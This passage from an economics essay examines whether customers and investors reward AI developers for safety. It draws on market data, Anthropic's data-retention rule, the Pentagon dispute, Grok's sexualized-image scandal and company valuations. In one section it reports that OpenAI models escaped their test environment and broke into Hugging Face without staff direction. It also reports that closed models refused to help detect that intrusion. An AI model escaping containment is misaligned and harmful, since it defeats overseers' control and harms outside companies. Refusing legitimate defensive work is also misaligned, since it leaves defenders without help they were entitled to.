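Their actual behavior was much less cautious. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18 percent had ever paid for a subscription with better privacy. The concern may still have been sincere, because people can't easily buy protection they don't know about. But the dollar figures are better evidence of which protections people prefer than of how much revenue a developer would gain by offering them.

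The experiment did not cover the models' own conduct, but the same method could. A researcher might offer hypothetical subscriptions that differ in price, coding score, cheating rate and refusal rate. Varying cheating and refusals separately would show whether customers object to safer models or only to the refusals that often come with them. Businesses could take part as well as consumers, and ideally participants would have some chance of receiving the subscription they chose, so that their answers had consequences.

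### What prices and new releases reveal

Economists can also observe real purchases. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, to study how strongly customers respond to price. Like Foster and colleagues in their work on factories, they had to separate the effect of a product's price from the effect of its appeal.

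In a simple comparison, a 1 percent lower price went with only 0.55 percent more use. The researchers then compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Capability and safety training are the same across these hosts, so neither can explain why one gets more business. With this and other controls, the estimated response doubled to 1.11 percent. Some of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. The estimate also doesn't measure how customers choose between Claude and ChatGPT. In Awan and colleagues' survey, about 35 percent of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch or stop using AI tools if the price rose by 25 percent. If they did as they said, that implies a loss of about 1.4 percent of customers for each 1 percent increase.

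To measure buyers' response to safety in the same way, a researcher would need versions of one model with different safeguards, sold at the same price. Anthropic comes close to offering this. Reuters describes Claude Fable 5 as a public version of the company's Mythos model, with guardrails that bar its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity. But Anthropic sells Mythos only to approved partners, so the number of customers for each model doesn't show which one buyers would prefer.

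Another approach is to compare equally capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than proprietary ones with the same score on an index of benchmarks. Yet open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose to about 45 percent in August 2025, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Many customers were paying a large premium for something the index didn't measure, and Demirer and colleagues suggest unmeasured capability, brand reputation, privacy concerns and customer support. Safety could account for part of the premium, but this comparison can't show how much. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, attributes customers' willingness to pay more to a model being much better or having "a trust advantage", but doesn't separate the two.

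A comparison of two models has the same weakness. Fradkin (2025) reports in *Demand for LLMs* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, but customers used Claude more. They may have trusted Anthropic more, found Claude better in ways the benchmark missed, or used coding tools that worked especially well with it.

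Researchers can track how customers switch between models after a new release. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models such as GPT-4o hardly changed. This fits Menlo's finding that customers upgraded within a supplier much more often than they changed suppliers. Anthropic's reputation presumably changed little in those weeks, so existing customers switched because they wanted the newer model, not to reward the company for its care.

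Customers sometimes switched developers. Demirer and colleagues report that programmers on OpenRouter widely preferred Anthropic's models until xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. The new model took substantial market share from Anthropic and Google. xAI later received an F in the AI Safety Index, so a weak safety record, if customers knew of it, did not stop xAI from attracting programmers, though a better record might have attracted more.

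Before-and-after comparisons work only if nothing else important happens at the same time. Fradkin also notes that a release must not draw customers onto or away from the marketplace, or the comparison will not separate new demand from switching. In the summer of 2026, several other important events coincided with one model's launch.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a new condition that it would keep business customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. For example, an attacker might split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. Eligible businesses had been able to arrange for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but at launch they couldn't do this with Fable.

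Like other misuse safeguards, the rule inconvenienced customers mostly to protect outsiders. A law firm, for instance, would have to let Anthropic store confidential material. The day after the launch, Reuters carried a report that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers examined the rule. Microsoft also kept Fable off in its Copilot office assistant unless a customer's administrator enabled it.

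A business that avoided Fable to protect its own data could truthfully tell a survey that it had acted on "security and safety". That answer could be mistaken for support for safer developers, even though the business had rejected a safeguard against misuse.

Ramp economist Ara Kharazian thought the retention rules had hampered Fable's adoption, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. The article attributes the rules to the Trump administration. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes them as part of the company's own safety work, and they took effect three days before the government intervened.

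That intervention took Fable off the market on June 12, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a government order, according to its statement in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. Fable returned on July 1, and its price changed several times that month, according to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026). Fradkin had found that new models usually gain users quickly and that their usage stabilizes within a few weeks. Fable was unavailable for 19 days of that early period, and businesses now had reason to worry about depending on it.

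Fable's sales after it returned were modest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that over about a month, Fable accounted for 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of their spending on its models. In July, businesses spent about three-quarters as much on Fable as on Sol. Ramp considered Fable the most capable model available but concluded that its extra performance wasn't worth the price of roughly $10 per million tokens, twice that of Sol.

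Price could explain much of the difference, depending on how strongly these customers respond to it. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organizations before its general release on July 9, according to 钛媒体's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？*. Sol was therefore widely available for 23 days in July and Fable for 31. If we ignore the small preview, daily spending on Fable was about 56 percent of daily spending on Sol. At twice Sol's price, that would buy about 28 percent as many tokens.

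If the price response of 1.11 from OpenRouter applied here, doubling the price would reduce use to about 46 percent of what it would otherwise be (2^−1.11). Fable's actual use would be about 40 percent lower than that, and the retention rule, the withdrawal or other causes could explain the gap. With a response of 1.85, price alone would explain the whole difference. But Fable's greater capability should have increased its use, so even a response of 1.85 wouldn't prove that the retention rule had no effect.

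Anthropic released another alternative, Claude Opus 5, on July 24. Willison (2026) lists Ramp's estimates of each Claude model's share of July spending, with Opus 5 at 3.5 percent and Fable at 8.0 percent. The Fable figure differs from Ramp's 11.4 percent, probably because the list uses a different total, but the two models' shares in the list can still be compared. Opus 5 was on sale for only eight days that month, so businesses spent about 1.7 times as much per day on it as on Fable.

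Both models came from the same developer with the same reputation, but they differed in more than capability. Opus 5 was less capable, but it was also cheaper and is not on Anthropic's list of models with the 30-day rule. Customers who chose it might have wanted to save money, keep their data private or avoid a model that the government had already taken away once.

Anthropic relaxed the rule less than three months after the launch. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to complaints from businesses, and notes that OpenAI had just announced a way to monitor safety without keeping customers' data. The headline overstates the change, because thirty-day retention remained the default. Eligible customers could temporarily choose to have Anthropic retain nothing, until a new system would let them keep the monitoring data in cloud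 storage they controlled.

If Fable's total sales had risen after the retention rule was relaxed, something else could have caused the increase. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 at about the same time, and Ramp reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently cut prices. By September, businesses were paying an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41 percent from March. Some businesses had also made cheaper models the default for their employees, which could have reduced Fable's use even if nobody objected to the retention rule.

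A better test would compare businesses that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep no data with businesses that had not. Suppose Fable's share of spending on Claude rose from 3 to 8 percent in the first group after Anthropic relaxed the rule, and from 9 to 11 percent in the second. The second group's 2-point rise would be an estimate of the effect of lower prices and the new model. Subtracting it from the first group's 5-point rise would give an estimated effect of 3 points for relaxing the rule.

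The estimate would be reliable only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Banks and hospitals are probably more common in the first group and may adopt new models more slowly, so the comparison should be between businesses of similar size in the same industry, all of which were eligible for the new option. Anthropic and the cloud companies that resell its models have the records needed for this comparison, but Ramp's published totals don't show which customers had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data.

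## Using sudden events to test whether customers punish unsafe conduct

Fable's price, availability and data rules all changed within a few months, so we can't tell from its sales how customers responded to any one change. A sudden scandal can be more informative. If use of a developer's chatbot changes sharply right after news breaks about the developer's conduct, and the chatbot itself hasn't changed, the news is probably the cause. Three such stories broke between December 2025 and July 2026, about sexualized images made with Grok, a dispute over military AI, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

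### Comparing before and after

Counting a chatbot's users before and after the news isn't enough, because the number might have changed anyway. The remedy is the one suggested for Fable's retention rule, which is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = change at the firm − change at comparable firms

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. If a chatbot was already losing users 2 percentage points a month faster than similar apps before an accident, a researcher using the method would wrongly blame the accident for that gap.

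Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, used a more careful version to study how shoppers respond when companies take controversial positions on issues such as abortion, gun control and racial justice. For each company, they looked for a weighted mix of other firms whose weekly sales had moved in parallel with its own over the previous two years. They chose the weights ω so that

ω₀ + ω₁ log(*y*₁) + ω₂ log(*y*₂) + …

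came as close as possible to the logarithm of the company's own sales. Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the other firms' sales, and ω₀ allows for a constant gap. The other weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and a penalty keeps a few firms from dominating the mix. After the company took its position, the same mix gave an estimate of what it would have sold if it had stayed silent. As a check, Conway and Boxell pretended that each event had happened a year earlier and reran the analysis. The pattern they had found around the real dates did not appear.

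AI developers are harder to study this way. A competitor makes a poor comparison because it may gain the customers that the firm loses. If 100 people move from ChatGPT to Claude, the difference between their customer counts changes by 200. Conway and Boxell could exclude each company's closest competitors and still have thousands of firms to compare it with, but most firms that resemble OpenAI compete with it. AI products also grow and shrink so fast that they rarely have a steady trend to project forward.

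### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

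Consumers reacted within a day. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on Saturday than on Friday, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). ChatGPT downloads fell 13 percent, its one-star reviews rose 775 percent, and Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store. On Monday, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

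These figures are less dramatic than they look. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand normally deletes the app each day, an increase of 295 percent would bring that to about four in a thousand. Downloads had risen 14 percent on Friday, so Saturday's fall only returned them to about Thursday's level. ChatGPT had 13 percent fewer American users on Saturday than on Friday, but only 2 percent fewer than a week earlier, so some of the drop was probably an ordinary weekend dip. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if just 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent.

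The QuitGPT boycott campaign had started in January, before the Pentagon deal. It claimed 2.5 million signatures, equal to about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, though some signers may not have canceled a subscription. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) estimates what a much larger boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying, the company would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4 percent of its $30 billion revenue target.

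ChatGPT had also been losing market share for over a year. Its share of the American app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The table shows estimates of the leading chatbot apps' shares of daily American users, taken from the March and April editions of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from a firm that tracks mobile apps.

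| App | August 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57% | 42% | 38.7% |
| Gemini | about 13% | 25% | about 25% |
| Grok | 12% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude | | nearly 4% | 10% |

ChatGPT lost an average of 2.5 points a month in the six months before the dispute and 3.3 points in March. The extra 0.8 points equal about 2 percent of its daily users. New downloads provide even less evidence that customers punished ChatGPT. Apptopia reports that from February to March, downloads rose 8 percent for ChatGPT and 7 percent for Gemini, which had no part in the dispute. March had three more days than February, so daily downloads of both apps fell slightly, by similar amounts.

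Claude's gain was much larger, but the dispute may not explain most of it. Claude's share had already risen from about 1.5 percent in January to nearly 4 percent in February, and the dispute came to a head only in the last days of February. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and that it stayed in the top ten afterward. Some of this boost seems to have faded by February 22, when Sensor Tower ranked Claude outside the top 20. Apptopia attributed Claude's success largely to product improvements and advertising rather than to support for Anthropic's stand.

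The dispute's estimated effect depends on how one projects Claude's earlier growth. If Claude had gained another 2.5 points in March, as it did in February, it would have reached about 6.5 percent, and the dispute would account for the remaining 3.5 points. But if its share had grown by the same factor as in February, it would have reached 10 percent without any dispute. No app can keep multiplying its share by more than 2.5 every month, so the dispute probably helped, though nobody can say by how much.

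The publicity may also have mattered more than people's opinion of Anthropic. In a Pew Research Center survey that ended four days before Trump's order, only 6 percent of American adults had ever used Claude, compared with 44 percent for ChatGPT (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). Many people may have first heard of Claude through the dispute.

Most of Claude's new popularity lasted through the summer. It had 16.6 percent of daily American app users in July and 14.4 percent in August, up from 1.3 percent in December, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), but monthly downloads had fallen 57 percent from their March high. Apptopia also found that the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 percent in January to 65.8 percent in May. Many seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT, as Ramp's business customers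 had done in January, whereas people switching in protest would presumably have stopped using ChatGPT. In a later analysis by Apptopia, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude did spend 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

Business customers reacted later, if at all. In Ramp's original figures, OpenAI's adoption rate was 35.9 percent in January and about 35.2 percent in March, going by the monthly changes in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). It then fell to 32.3 percent in April. Companies may take a month or two to drop a supplier, so the April drop could be a delayed reaction to the Pentagon deal. But Anthropic had been gaining business customers quickly since before the dispute.

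Even the clearest part of the response, the surge in uninstalls on February 28, may not have been about AI safety. The United States launched military strikes on Iran that day. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some people may have downloaded Claude to protest against him or the war. It was also unclear how much the two companies' policies differed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's agreement contained the same core protections Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Few users could have compared the contracts, so they were responding to the companies' reputations.

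The government, also a customer, punished Anthropic for the restriction that consumers rewarded. Anthropic lost its place on a contract worth up to $200 million, and the supply-chain label threatened its business with other military contractors. We would expect this from the evidence on New York's garages. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a product it was paying for, while much of the protection those limits offered would go to people under surveillance or in the path of a weapon.

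Amodei also justified the restriction by saying that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes the engineer and former Navy pilot Missy Cummings, who agrees that the models are unreliable but says that Anthropic's own hype helped persuade the military to use them. If Amodei and Cummings are right, the government penalized a precaution that would have protected its own forces. A buyer that judges the danger differently from the seller can therefore reject even a safeguard that benefits the buyer.

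### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

This was much closer to a safety failure than the Pentagon deal was. It also harmed an outside company rather than OpenAI's customers, so it tests whether buyers punish a developer for harming others. OpenAI did not visibly lose business. According to Ramp, OpenAI's adoption rate was 39.5 percent in June, 39.7 percent in July, 39.8 percent in August and 40.6 percent in September.

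OpenAI's revenue grew much faster than its number of business customers. Willison quotes a press report that its annualized revenue had risen 35 percent in the quarter to date, to over $40 billion, which the report attributed to the launch of GPT-5.6. That model became generally available less than two weeks before the break-in became public. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among American businesses in the third quarter, and that Ramp's economist linked this to its new products' appeal to programmers. But in Ramp's data, Anthropic's adoption rate rose more than OpenAI's in both July and August, so OpenAI's faster growth was presumably in spending.

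A difference-in-differences comparison of the adoption rates gives an absurd result. OpenAI's rate fell by 0.1 points in June, the last full month before the news, and rose by 0.09 in August, the first full month after it. Anthropic's rose by 1.4 points in June and 0.34 in August. OpenAI's monthly growth therefore improved by 0.19 points while Anthropic's worsened by 1.06, which would mean that breaking into another company raised OpenAI's monthly growth by 1.25 points. A better explanation is that OpenAI had a strong new model while businesses were slow to take up Anthropic's Fable.

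The launch may have hidden some punishment, since OpenAI's revenue might have risen by more than 35 percent without the break-in. The adoption rate would also miss a small loss. Ramp later revised Anthropic's August figure by 0.3 points, and an error of that size in OpenAI's rate would hide the departure of about one in 130 of its business customers. A company that halved its spending on OpenAI would also still count as a customer. But the figures do rule out a mass departure of businesses in the two or three months after the news.

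The break-in may have changed OpenAI's reputation for capability as well as safety, because it showed that the company's models could find and exploit a previously unknown weakness in another company's systems. A business choosing a model for difficult technical work might have been both alarmed and impressed. Those reactions could cancel out in the sales figures, so a researcher would need to ask customers what they concluded from the news.

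Hugging Face did turn away from the leading American developers, but because their misuse safeguards blocked a legitimate and urgent need. It said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* also reports that commercial safeguards led analysts to switch to a Chinese model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models generally refuse requests related to cybersecurity, since the same knowledge can help attackers.

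Advocates of open models used the example to argue their case. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defense, and Nvidia argued that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face has long campaigned for open-source AI and Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so neither is impartial.

Ramp's data show no sign that other businesses followed. Among businesses that buy AI, the share using platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones, grew by an average of 0.26 percentage points a month from January to June. It then grew at nearly the same pace, 0.3 points a month, from 5.8 percent in June to 6.1 percent in July and 6.4 percent in August. However, payment records don't include free downloads.

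### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to remove the clothes from real women and children in photographs. Grok's account on X publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the total at around 3 million images between December 29 and January 9, about 23,000 of which probably depicted minors.

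Grok's share of American chatbot use rose from 14 percent in December to 17.8 percent in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The January shares for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini total 100 percent, so these figures apparently exclude other chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026) gives Grok's January share as 15.2 percent, which appears to come from the same data with other apps included.

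Growth before the scandal does not fully account for the increase. In the Reuters figures, Grok gained about 12 points over the previous 11 months, or 1.1 a month, and then 3.8 in January alone. Kantrowitz notes that downloads surged just as the news broke. An analyst quoted by Reuters suspected that Grok grew mainly because of promotion on X. X displays Grok prominently and includes it in some paid subscriptions, which could explain a long rise. This promotion could explain the January jump only if X promoted Grok more heavily that month.

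The scandal may have attracted users by publicizing what Grok could do. The people who asked for the images got what they wanted, and the harm fell on the women and children in them. The event is therefore a flawed test of reputation, because the bad publicity also advertised a feature. It is still strong evidence that a developer can gain consumers in the same month that it causes serious harm to others. Reuters found in February that the chatbot would still produce such images when asked, although X had stopped Grok's public account from doing so.

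Consumers did leave Grok later. Its share of daily app users slipped in March, and its number of daily American users fell 28.2 percent from April to June, according to Apptopia. Those who left seem to have been mostly casual users. If disgust over the images had driven them away, they would probably have left in January or February, when the scandal was in the news. Boredom or better rivals seem more likely causes.

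Its growth among businesses came later still. Ramp reports that SpaceX's AI division reached 4 percent of businesses in July, after its fastest monthly growth in a year. By October it had reached 6.3 percent. Its bad safety reputation evidently did not keep those businesses away permanently, though others may have avoided Grok because of it.

Several other changes could have brought in the new business customers. The division released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Grok 4.7 on September 21. *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the newer model was better at programming and still cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Kharazian credits the growth to strong coding products and to a popular agent called Grok Bot. The division, which now calls itself SpaceXSI, also says that the maker of Cursor, a coding tool, joined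 it on August 14 (SpaceXSI, 2026). If Ramp counts payments for Cursor as payments to SpaceX's AI division, some of the October increase could come from existing Cursor customers rather than businesses that had chosen Grok.

### Spending after 116 corporate stances

Conway and Boxell's study of 116 stances that companies took between 2011 and early 2022 provides a benchmark for how large such reactions are and how long they last. It uses card records that account for about 20 percent of American consumer spending, so it measures purchases rather than survey answers or online posts. Conway and Boxell inferred which customers agreed with a stance from their donations to political and charitable causes, and trained a model to predict the views of people who had not donated.

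When a quarter of consumers had heard of a company's stance, its revenue rose by an average of 3 percent in the following month. After that, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These averages combine much larger reactions in opposite directions. In the first month, donors who agreed with the stance spent 19 percent more at the company, and donors who disagreed spent 12 percent less. About half of this difference remained after ten months.

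Few stances attract that much attention. A company's typical stance came to the notice of only 3 percent of consumers, and the study assumes that the effect is proportional to awareness:

change in revenue ≈ 3% × (share of consumers aware ÷ 25%)

For the typical stance, that is a gain of less than 0.4 percent for one month. Companies also tended to take positions their customers already agreed with, so a company that chose its position at random would do worse.

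The Pentagon dispute resembles these stances most closely, because it divided people along political lines. In March, ChatGPT lost an estimated 2 percent or so more of its daily users than expected, which is modest, like the average effect in the study. Claude's growth was far larger than any effect Conway and Boxell found, but Claude started with a small user base and had recently been advertised to a huge television audience. The study also makes it more plausible that some of the reaction to the dispute was real and lasted for months, even though the total effect on OpenAI was small.

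The break-in and the image scandal fit the comparison less well. People take sides over abortion, but hardly anyone favors a developer losing control of its agents, so few supporters would offset the customers who object. But a shopper can express a political view by going to a different store with almost no effort or expense, while a business that has built its software around one company's models needs time and money to switch. Conway and Boxell studied consumers, so their results are a weak guide to how a bank or a software firm would respond.

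Their figures help explain why reactions to safety news are so hard to find in AI sales. A stance that a quarter of the country has heard about changes a company's revenue by about 3 percent for a month. OpenAI's revenue grew 35 percent in part of one quarter, around the launch of a strong model. A 3 percent effect would be easy to miss during such fast growth, and a developer could offset it by releasing a better model a few weeks earlier.

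## What investors reward

A better model costs billions of dollars to train, and for years AI developers' sales were too small to pay for one. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. In early 2025 it was spending more than twice its revenue on computing, according to Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the company's share prospectus. By Alchian's test of realized profits, the company should have disappeared. It survived because investors who expected large profits later covered its losses.

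Investors therefore select among developers separately from customers. Customers pay for existing models, while investors decide who can afford to build the next one. Their money also helps a developer get credit from its suppliers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held most of it. But Rijo reports that the company had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Suppliers are unlikely to have agreed to those contracts on the basis of its past profits.

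In principle, investors could care more about safety than customers, who want a model that works this month. An investor who plans to hold shares for ten years has reason to worry about a disaster in year eight, though the option to sell before then weakens that incentive.

### Valuations since 2023

A company's *valuation* is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The table lists selected funding rounds and mergers. "Reported" marks valuations that come from the press rather than the companies.

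| Developer | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2023 | $10 billion (reported) | $29 billion (reported) |
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $450 million | about $4 billion (reported) |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
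| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $119.5 billion | about $1.5 trillion |
| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| xAI | March 2025 | none (merger with X) | $113 billion, including X |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion (reported) |
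| xAI | February 2026 | none (merger with SpaceX) | $250 billion (reported) |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion (reported) | $32 billion (reported) |
| Z.ai | January 2026 | $558 million | about $6.6 billion |

Anthropic's valuation first passed OpenAI's in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion and OpenAI's in March as $852 billion. The $119.5 billion raised in November came from Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and a private sale of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

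Amounts raised can overstate the cash a developer has received, because investors may pay in installments or attach conditions. Valuations set in mergers are weaker evidence than those set by outside buyers. Elon Musk controlled both companies in each of xAI's mergers, so he was in effect both buyer and seller.

Between March 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's valuation grew by a factor of 6.2, OpenAI's by 2.8 and xAI's by 2.2. The three companies rank in the same order on the July 2026 AI Safety Index. But three firms are too few to rule out chance, and Z.ai, which scored higher than xAI, was worth less than a thirtieth as much in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue also gave investors a more obvious reason to prefer it.

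### How much revenue explains

Any valuation can be written as

valuation = annual revenue × multiple

where the *multiple* is what investors pay for each dollar of revenue. A high multiple means they expect fast growth, wide margins or low risk. If they valued safety for its own sake, apart from its effect on current sales, it should raise the multiple. The next table multiplies Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which Rijo took from its filings, by four. It uses the quarter in which each funding round took place, except for the November offering, where the latest available quarter was the third.

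| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $18.9 billion | 20 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $46.2 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $67.8 billion | 22 |

From February to November 2026, the valuation grew by a factor of 3.9 and revenue by a factor of 3.6, so the ratio of valuation to revenue rose by only about 10 percent. A growing safety premium could therefore explain only a small part of the gain, and better profit margins or general enthusiasm for AI could also explain that part.

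Investors may still have valued Anthropic's reputation for safety. If that reputation brought in customers, its value would already be part of revenue. A steady multiple of about 20 could also have included a safety premium. To detect one, we would have to compare Anthropic with a similar developer that has a worse reputation for safety.

OpenAI is the closest match to Anthropic. Its annualized revenue passed $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes puts its latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion, or up to 31 times revenue. OpenAI was therefore hoping for a higher price per dollar of revenue than Anthropic received, the opposite of what we would expect if investors paid a large premium for safety. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's valuation is a target rather than a price investors paid, and the two companies may account for sales through cloud partners differently.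 OpenAI also has far more consumers, and investors may expect advertising revenue from them.

Computing power helps explain why investors put so much money into xAI despite its F on the index. Kharazian credits SpaceX's AI division with an immense advantage in computing, and even its rivals pay for access. SpaceX's prospectus lists a contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic, which has the best safety score, is therefore helping to finance a developer with an F, though either side can cancel the contract on 90 days' notice.

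Some investors also sell computing power to the AI developers they fund. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment Pulse, and Google, another large shareholder, has cloud contracts with the company worth about $121 billion. Both gain when a developer grows and buys more computing power, whatever they think of its safety testing.

Professional analysts seem to give safety little explicit weight. Before Anthropic's offering, PitchBook (2026), a firm that studies private companies, scored AI developers on five weighted dimensions and gave Anthropic 8.2 and OpenAI 4.8. None of the five is called safety. The closest is governance, but PitchBook's discussion of it is about how simple the corporate structure is and whether the founders would keep control, and a developer could do well on both while testing its models badly.

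### Money raised on a safety mission

Safe Superintelligence seems to be a clear case of investors paying for safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, which they said would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Three months later they raised $1 billion, and Reuters reported a valuation of $5 billion and a staff of ten. By April 2025 the company's reported valuation was $32 billion, though it still had no product.

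The company had no revenue, so revenue can't explain its valuation. But investors may have been paying for Sutskever, whose research had helped produce modern AI, rather than for his mission. Investors also backed Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whose company, Thinking Machines Lab, did not make safety its central purpose. In July 2025 it announced a first round of $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, also before releasing a product. That was twice the money and more than twice the valuation of Safe Superintelligence's first round, although enthusiasm for AI had grown in the ten months between the two rounds.

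Meta's behavior also supports the talent explanation. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, after Sutskever refused, moved to hire Gross, who soon left to join Meta. Meta has one of the weaker scores on the AI Safety Index, so it was probably more interested in the people than in the company's mission.

Investors may simply have made a long-shot bet on capability. If a company with a working superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion, a 0.32 percent chance of building one would justify a $32 billion valuation. The company promises both extraordinary capability and safety, so we can't tell from its valuation which one investors wanted. Better evidence would come from comparing two equally famous teams of researchers that raised money in the same month, where only one planned to put safety ahead of speed.

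Some investors have cared about safety, especially when companies were new. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded research on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Such money can matter more than its size suggests, because it helps careful developers get started even if the wider market ignores safety.

But investors who care about safety may not keep their stakes. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also gave money to work on AI risk, bought a large early stake in Anthropic and then collapsed in a fraud. Augment Pulse reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake, about 8 percent of Anthropic, to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million. That price values the whole company at about $11 billion. The buyers later made large profits, and nothing suggests that they shared FTX's reasons for investing.

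### What Anthropic told shareholders

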